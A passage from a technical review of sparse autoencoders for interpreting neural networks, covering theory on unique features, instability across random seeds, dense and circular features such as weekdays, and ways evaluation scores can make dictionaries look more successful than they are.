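The benefit did not carry over to real networks. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the five-step autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK (0.148 against 0.166), but its dictionaries agreed slightly less from run to run (0.797 against 0.813). The same happened on an image model. The paper attributes this to difficulties in training the autoencoder. Another possibility is that real activations don't fit the sparse model that produced the synthetic data, so there would be no true code for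 a better encoder to find.

### A theory of unique features

In their theory, Peng and colleagues assume that real activations fit the sparse model, and they call the true features atoms. They also assume that the length of any combination of up to $2k$ directions is at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of strengths. This is stricter than requiring that no such combination cancels out. In the plane, this stricter assumption allows only one active feature.

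Their first theorem, on uniqueness, assumes that every set of $k$ atoms occurs together on some possible input, with enough variety in the strengths. Under that assumption, no other dictionary of the same size can rebuild every input exactly with at most $k$ active directions, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than $k$. A dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms would need at least $2k$ active directions on some input.

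The assumption about combinations can't be literally true of language, where some features exclude each other. A theorem about exact reconstruction also says little directly about an autoencoder with too few latents that only approximates the activations. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with that case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom $i$, approximately, if

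$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or on the number of atoms. Larger dictionaries leave less in the tail, so they recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents and that no atom is nearly always accompanied by another.

If the probability of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of atoms in the dictionary. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In the paper's simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

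Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with a width of 3,072, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with a width of 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

If larger dictionaries keep the latents that smaller ones found and add new ones, a small dictionary's latents should reappear in all the larger ones. When the researchers matched latents by direction, 72.6% of the 4,096 latents in a medium-sized dictionary reappeared for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other model. When they matched latents by the texts on which they were active, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to reappear, as the recovery principle predicts.

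Autoencoders trained on different collections of text should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched across datasets, with a median of 1%. This suggests that similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between autoencoders. However, PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because small changes in the data can rotate directions with nearly equal variance into one another.

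The third prediction is about feature splitting, where a broad latent in a small dictionary splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. If the broad feature and the narrow ones are all atoms, the broad one should eventually reappear. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent covered the initial letter "a" and was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them, because another latent now covered "ab". With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent was again active on 95%. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that the splitting occurred because $k$, the number of active latents, was too small.

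These results make it more plausible that embedding models have stable, sparse features. But the measured persistence goes far beyond what the theorems guarantee, so the experiments test the general idea more than the theorems' exact conditions. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the activations passed between layers of language models, which most work with sparse autoencoders uses.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

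The results for those models look less encouraging. An autoencoder's parameters start at random values set by a number called the seed. If its latents were the network's features, they shouldn't depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They matched latents in one autoencoder with latents in the other, and counted a match as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

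Only 30% of the latents were shared between training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The figure was 42% for an autoencoder with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Even after seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, making nine in total, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

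Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. Peng and colleagues would say that each run recovers some of the true features and fills the rest of the dictionary with mixtures.

We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these views is right. Peng and colleagues got their figures of about 70% by comparing only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. Peng and colleagues also looked for matches in larger dictionaries, which offer more candidates. The number of shared latents can also rise while their share falls. A 42% share of 33,000 latents is about 14,000, and a 30% share of 131,000 is about 39,000, although these figures come from different models. Peng and colleagues blame several known faults of autoencoders on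 too few active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that raising the number of active latents made the dictionaries agree less, which doesn't fit the theory well.

In a larger experiment, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This agrees with the recovery principle, since the common features are the ones that reappear.

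Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents arise in much the same way as the ambiguity in the plane. They built a synthetic layer of width 32 with 100 features, eight active at a time. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents from the shared plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoders found roughly the right plane but divided it differently.

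In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy a smaller region than the stable ones, and that region is much the same in every run. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents take up 59–65% of the layer's width, against about 80% for the stable ones. Their region still has far more dimensions than a plane. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable latent has this origin.

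More training data helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a variant of the TopK rule, only 2.2% of latents had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. Their theoretical analysis must assume that the best dictionary is unique, because no amount of data can make it unique. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

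Stability also depends on the kind of autoencoder. With the older ReLU design and its sparsity penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable when about the same number were active. But those autoencoders explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. Greater stability also doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more accurate. If two features always occur together, every run may learn the same merged latent, such as "sidewalktree". Runs can therefore agree on a dictionary that doesn't match the network's own features, although if they disagree, at least one of their dictionaries must be wrong.

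### Features that are active much of the time

Some latents are not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents might be accidents of training, or they might represent features that are present in the network much of the time.

Sun and colleagues showed that dense latents arise from the activations themselves. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of the activations that its dense latents represent, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the part represented by an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder learned dense ones as before.

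Many dense latents have a recognisable function. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Some raise or lower the probability of all tokens with a given first letter. Others affect how spread out the model's predictions are. Every token has a position, so it makes sense for a model to represent position all the time.

Most dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. This is another reason not to treat the number of active latents as the number of features present.

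Dense features break the condition on combinations, since a feature that is always present accompanies every other feature. Suppose feature 0 is active on every input. For any constant $c$, we can write

$$a_0 g_0 + \sum_{j} a_j g_j = \Big(a_0 - c\sum_{j} a_j\Big) g_0 + \sum_{j} a_j\,(g_j + c\,g_0).$$

As long as the strength of feature 0 stays positive, the new code has the same number of active features and gives the same activations. All the sparse features have changed direction, so we can't tell from the activations which directions are right. But each sparse feature is still active on the same inputs. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for features that form a hierarchy, where a narrow feature such as "jazz" never appears without a broad one such as "music". A large enough dictionary then recovers the inputs on which each feature is active, but not necessarily its direction.

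The method can tolerate a few dense features, although they use up some of the active latents and make the other directions less certain. If most of a network's features were dense, $k$ would be comparable to the width, or larger, and there would be no sparse code to find. Counting dense latents doesn't show how close a network is to that point, because training pushes the autoencoder towards sparse codes whether or not the network's features are sparse.

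## Features as directions: the linearity condition

For a sparse autoencoder to work, features must be linear as well as sparse, because the formula $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$ treats every feature as linear. Researchers use "linear" for several different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly "not a single claim". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that earlier work has not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. They argue that it becomes well defined only once we specify the model, the place in the model, what counts as a feature, and the data.

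### Three things "linear" can mean

One claim is additivity, which means that the activation vector is a sum of contributions that each depend only on their own feature. If a text is in Korean and about football, the vector contains one part for Korean and one for football, and the Korean part would be the same if the text were about cooking.

A stricter claim is that each feature has a single direction. Feature $j$ then contributes $a_j g_j$, so a stronger feature gives a longer vector in the same direction.

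The remaining claim is that a linear threshold can detect each feature. This means that each feature $j$ has a vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ such that $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ is positive exactly when the feature is present. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws much the same distinctions. It reports that linear thresholds work for many concepts in modern models, but notes that this doesn't guarantee consistent directions.

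Single directions don't guarantee that thresholds work either. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, if at most two features are present, the activations without feature 2 fill the wedge between the other two directions, and the activations with it fill the remaining 240 degrees. A threshold divides the plane along a straight line, so it can't separate these two regions.

Seven points spaced evenly around a circle show the reverse. A straight line can separate any one point from the other six, so a threshold can detect each of them. But a position on the circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent it.

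A sparse autoencoder relies on all three claims. Its decoder adds up the latents' contributions, which requires features to combine by addition. The decoder also gives each latent one direction, so a feature must have a single direction to match one latent. If a feature needs two dimensions, the decoder can still rebuild it from several latents, but no single latent will match it. The encoder turns each latent on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so a threshold on that sum must be able to tell whether the feature is present.

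When features do add up along single directions, we can see what a threshold has to overcome:

$$g_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength and the second is interference from the other features. A threshold on this sum works if the feature's strength, whenever it is present, is greater than the range over which the interference varies. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove that for certain dictionaries, thresholds identify exactly the active features if few enough are active. They assume that every active feature has a strength of exactly one, because interference could hide a very weak feature.

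A threshold can still recover features accurately in some cases where a purely linear formula cannot. For example, two rare features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while any linear formula leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

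### The geometry each encoder assumes

Some encoders do not use thresholds, and they make different assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the popular designs in terms of projection. The encoder computes $v_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for each latent, then projects the list $v$ by replacing it with the nearest list in some allowed set. ReLU allows only lists without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries be non-zero. If $v$ is (0.9, 0.4, −0.2), ReLU gives (0.9, 0.4, 0), and TopK with $k=1$ gives (0.9, 0, 0). JumpReLU, which leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, combines two projections.

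The choice of set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active only if its $v_i$ is among the $k$ largest. When the constants $b_i$ are zero, doubling $x$ doubles every $v_i$ and leaves their order unchanged, so whether the latent is active depends only on the direction of $x$. The latent's region then consists of wedges that spread out from the origin.

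For a latent to be active on only one concept, the region where it activates has to fit that concept. ReLU and JumpReLU can therefore do this only if a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK requires concepts to lie at different angles and, because it uses $k$ latents for every input, to have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not those close to it. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's active points that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, and at most 0.5 on one that no line could. A latent that fires on all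 of a cluster and on two others of the same size scores 0.5. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both kinds of cluster.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a blog post about this work, that a latent will never activate for a concept that doesn't fit its geometry. In their experiment, however, the latents did activate on the cluster that didn't fit, but also on its neighbours. This is arguably worse than not activating, which at least doesn't mislead anyone.

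Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder for concepts that no flat boundary separates and that differ in dimension. They call it SpaDE, for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activations, and its value depends on how far away the input is:

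$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(t(x) - \lambda \|x - w_i\|^2\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale, and the encoder sets $t(x)$ for each input so that the latents add up to one. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2. Then $t$ is 0.85, and the latents are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the second squared distance were 1.5, only the first latent would be active. So the number of active latents can vary between inputs, and each latent is active for inputs in a region around its prototype.

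SpaDE scored a perfect 1 on both kinds of cluster in two dimensions. In 128 dimensions, with one choice of settings, it used almost exactly as many latents for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also ran tests on real networks, small two-layer language models that they trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. They took the parts of speech as the concepts. These formed clusters of different dimensions, so TopK needed a different $k$ for each. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech.

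The image experiment used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and about 200 million activation vectors from pictures in ten classes. SpaDE had the best-matching latents for every class, with a perfect score of 1 on a few, including tench (a fish), French horns and petrol pumps.

These results show that the choice of encoder matters, but they don't show that SpaDE finds a network's own features. The researchers chose the parts of speech and image classes, and the networks may not use them as units. The concepts are also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, whereas superposition is about many features that can occur together. The DINOv2 autoencoders had only 200 latents for a layer of width 768, so they could not list more features than the layer has coordinates.

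### Days of the week on a circle

The day of the week is the best-studied feature that seems to need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstruction from one group showed the seven days in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

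The circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane and could be one term in a sum, but it isn't a single direction. A day at angle $\theta$ contributes $\cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, an open model, answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved its activations to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, where guessing among seven days would give 7 on average, so a network can evidently have the circle without being able to calculate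 with it.

A circle in the activations also doesn't prove that the underlying feature is two-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles like the one for the months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that each have a single direction. We also don't know how common two-dimensional features are. The groups for days, months and years ranked between 9th and 28th of 1,000 on a statistical score for features that don't break down into simpler ones. Engels and colleagues couldn't say why they found so few other interpretable ones.

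### Many latents for one curve

An autoencoder could represent the whole circle with a few latents that span the plane. Most points would then need two of them at once, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. It is cheaper to spread many latents around the circle and use the nearest. With $N$ evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average squared error on a circle of radius one is

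$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}.$$

The reconstruction error is 18% of the squared length with four latents, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. Each extra latent improves the score, even though the circle is still a single feature.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and observed this tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens of them. They worry that a large dictionary might use its latents for a few common curves and miss rarer features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

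However, the tiling stopped when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. A likely reason is that ReLU latents have flat boundaries. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1, but 63 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. Michaud and colleagues say that if real features vary in radius like this, curves may not be a problem for large dictionaries.

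Real weekday activations vary in strength, but perhaps not in this way. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their circle grows along a separate direction, so the points form a cone. A flat boundary through the tip of a cone cuts off the same range of angles at every radius, which would make tiling possible again.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. (A "manifold" here is a curved shape with few dimensions.) They trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For features such as days, colours and temperatures, they counted the latents needed to reconstruct the shape. The reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. No small group of latents captured the shape, which was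 instead spread across many partly redundant ones.

Different latents were most active around different days of the week. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Anyone who read these latents one at a time could give each a sensible label, such as "Monday" or "the 1960s", without learning that the latents in each set belong to one curve.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that tiling could also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways.

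Using seven latents for the seven days is a mistake only if the points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues thought they might, because adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day towards its neighbour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect to clock times. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move away from the circle changed it by one to two hours.

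Prompts expressing uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved inwards but mostly stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

They also found good evidence of additivity. When they put each of the seven days at the end of the same text, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven by the same amount. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

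A dictionary with one latent per weekday may therefore list the states almost correctly and miss only their arrangement. This argument is less convincing for colour or temperature, which vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, and note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Redesigning the tool

If the encoder doesn't match the geometry of the features, researchers can use a different encoder, such as SpaDE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes another, in which the basic unit is a group of latents, so a single unit can cover the plane of the months. Researchers can also keep an ordinary autoencoder and group its latents afterwards.

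Single directions are not a permanent requirement of the method, as this reply says, but a new encoder has its own condition for success. SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and a subspace design assumes that features fill subspaces. Hindupur and colleagues say that to judge an encoder's assumptions we would need to know the true structure of the concepts in a network, and that a complete account of that structure "remains elusive". They based SpaDE's two properties on what earlier studies had reported about existing models, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every case.

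A later comparison supports their caution. *From States to Dynamics*, which Hindupur co-wrote, used its eight types of OthelloGPT autoencoder to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the latents changed from one move to the next. A gated autoencoder, an older design, did better than SpaDE and the other types. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the raw activations.

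The right settings also depend on the geometry. Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. Nobody knows the shapes in real activations in advance, so this method can't be used to choose the number for them.

Studying the latents of an imperfect autoencoder can reveal some of the geometry, which could help in designing a better one. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way, using an ordinary dictionary and grouping latents with similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried that grouping on the latents for colours, days and temperatures, it failed to separate the three. Grouping latents that tend to fire together worked better, and also revealed an unfamiliar curve that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific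 measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

It also helps to know what to look for. A circle of weekdays is easy to recognise because everyone knows the order of the days. Engels and colleagues found other high-scoring groups of latents that they couldn't interpret, and they couldn't tell whether these were real features with an unfamiliar shape or not features at all.

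## How a sparse autoencoder can look successful when it is not

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so researchers can't mark a dictionary against the right answers. They rely on substitute measures instead, as Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explains. Most of these measure something less ambitious than what the researchers want to know. We can arrange the kinds of success as a ladder:

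1. Running: the autoencoder accepts the activations and returns a dictionary.
2. Reconstruction: a few latents at a time rebuild the activations closely.
3. Naming: someone can write descriptions that predict when the latents are active.
4. Recovery: the latents match the sparse features that make up the activations.
5. Use: those features are the ones the network computes with.

The order isn't strict, since a dictionary could recover a feature that nobody can describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that naming tests assume a latent's meaning fits into a few words. Researchers usually care about recovery and use, but reconstruction and naming are fairly easy to measure, so it is tempting to treat good results on those as evidence of recovery or use.

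Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of 512 highly active latents from an autoencoder for Pythia-70M help to predict whether a film review is positive. The method compares each latent with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that mimics its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the labels. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 latents passed. The test is a sensible guard against chance correlations, but it can't establish Enkhbayar's claim that the 129 are genuine computational features and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. A latent for the word "terrible" could pass even if Pythia made no use of it, and a latent for commas could fail even if it matched a feature perfectly.

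### Readable latents in random networks

One way to find out what a test measures is to try it on something that ought to fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

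They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced every parameter with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and randomised the layers between input and output. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise by replacing the embedding with a new random vector each time a token appeared.

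For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times the layer's width. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent was active. The score is the probability that a correct marking gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

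In the largest model, the naming scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for the two versions and often far worse for the control. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text made little difference. Naming scores didn't rise with reconstruction quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, a tiny autoencoder with only four active latents explained much less variance than the usual ones, but its latents got similar naming scores.

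The latents themselves were different, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, in the texts where it is most active, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is zero if it fires on a single token, and about 2.1 if it fires equally on eight. In trained networks, this entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later latents respond to something more general than particular words. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Trained networks also had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. In random networks, descriptions were usually worse for latents that covered more tokens.

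For example, in layer 20 of a fully randomised network, one latent activated on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as being about individuals or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only the description would think the network had learned an abstract concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues also got high naming scores on a GPT-2 with random parameters. The latents from that network did not reappear when they changed the autoencoder's seed, so the stability check showed a difference that the naming scores had not. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers accepted Heap's results but thought the naming procedure partly explained them. This report is second-hand, but the "Stark" description does suggest that the procedure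 was generous.

Bricken and colleagues, however, had earlier found that naming scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models, though the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. In a study of chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language gives different results because it comes in sparse units that already have meanings. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare and means something whenever it appears, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the input.

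### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for readable latents in random networks. One is that the input already has sparse structure and a random network preserves it. If an input vector is a sparse sum of features, multiplying it by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j \,(W g_j).$$

$W$ changes the directions and lengths of the features, but the same features are still present at the same strengths. This is true whether $W$ is learned or random. An autoencoder that found the new directions would have recovered real features of the activations, but they would be features of the text that the network had only passed along.

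The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues built artificial inputs of width 256 from 512 features, with an average of five active in each input, and passed them through a small random network with ReLU units. They did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. Before the data passed through the network, autoencoders found much sparser codes for the artificial inputs than for the noise, at the same quality of reconstruction. Afterward, they could code the noise almost as sparsely as the artificial inputs, even though the network had learned nothing.

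Heap and colleagues don't say whether random language models mainly preserve structure from their input or create it. If they preserve it, the latents may describe the activations correctly and mislead only when taken as evidence of learning. If they create it, the latents may not correspond to features of anything, even when the code is sparse and the reconstruction is good.

### Known features that autoencoders missed

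Researchers can directly measure how well an autoencoder recovers features when the data is artificial. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations of width 100 from 3,200 features with random directions. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, to match the data.

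The experiments covered four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose direction matched theirs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, which would have seemed acceptable by the standard of Templeton and colleagues' Claude dictionaries, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and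 the others 7 to 9%.

Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would suggest. The low percentages are therefore less damning than they look, because in the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 60% of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK might be good enough for a researcher who wants to summarise typical activations, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous feature should not be satisfied with it.

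These failures could be the fault of the autoencoders or of data that don't meet the conditions. In the requirement from compressed sensing, the quantity that the constant $C$ multiplies is

$$k \ln(m/k) = 20 \times \ln(160) \approx 101.$$

The width is 100, so the data are close to the borderline, and whether they meet the requirement depends on $C$. The worst-case guarantee is far too weak to help.

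TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features, so the activations must have contained enough information to identify them. The other three designs had data from the same source and dictionaries of the same size, so they failed because of how they were designed. TopK succeeded even though it always used 20 latents, while the number of active features varied from input to input, typically between about 11 and 29.

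The experiment can't show why TopK did worse on the uneven version. The rarest features were active about once in 300,000 inputs, so TopK may have missed many of them for lack of examples. The data may also have been harder to decode, or training may have got stuck. The experiment does show that explained variance is a poor guide to recovery, since designs that explained the same 71% of the variance differed about fivefold in how many features they found.

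Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for the TopK autoencoder and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. All four still explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Autoencoders with random parts

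For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had to use indirect tests. They reasoned that if standard scores reflect what an autoencoder has learned, one that can't learn properly should score much worse. They built three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second had fixed random encoder weights and learned only its thresholds and decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

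The main experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A handicapped version scored 0.87 on naming, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The best handicapped versions scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on both.

Probing tests whether the single latent most associated with a property, such as the language of a text, can predict that property. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, a trained selector chooses some of the latents for "Paris", and researchers replace them with those for "Tokyo". They then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

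The best handicapped version was a different one for each test, as the scores for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

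No handicapped version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs per version. Korznikov and colleagues say the handicapped versions "match" trained autoencoders, but it would be fairer to say they come surprisingly close.

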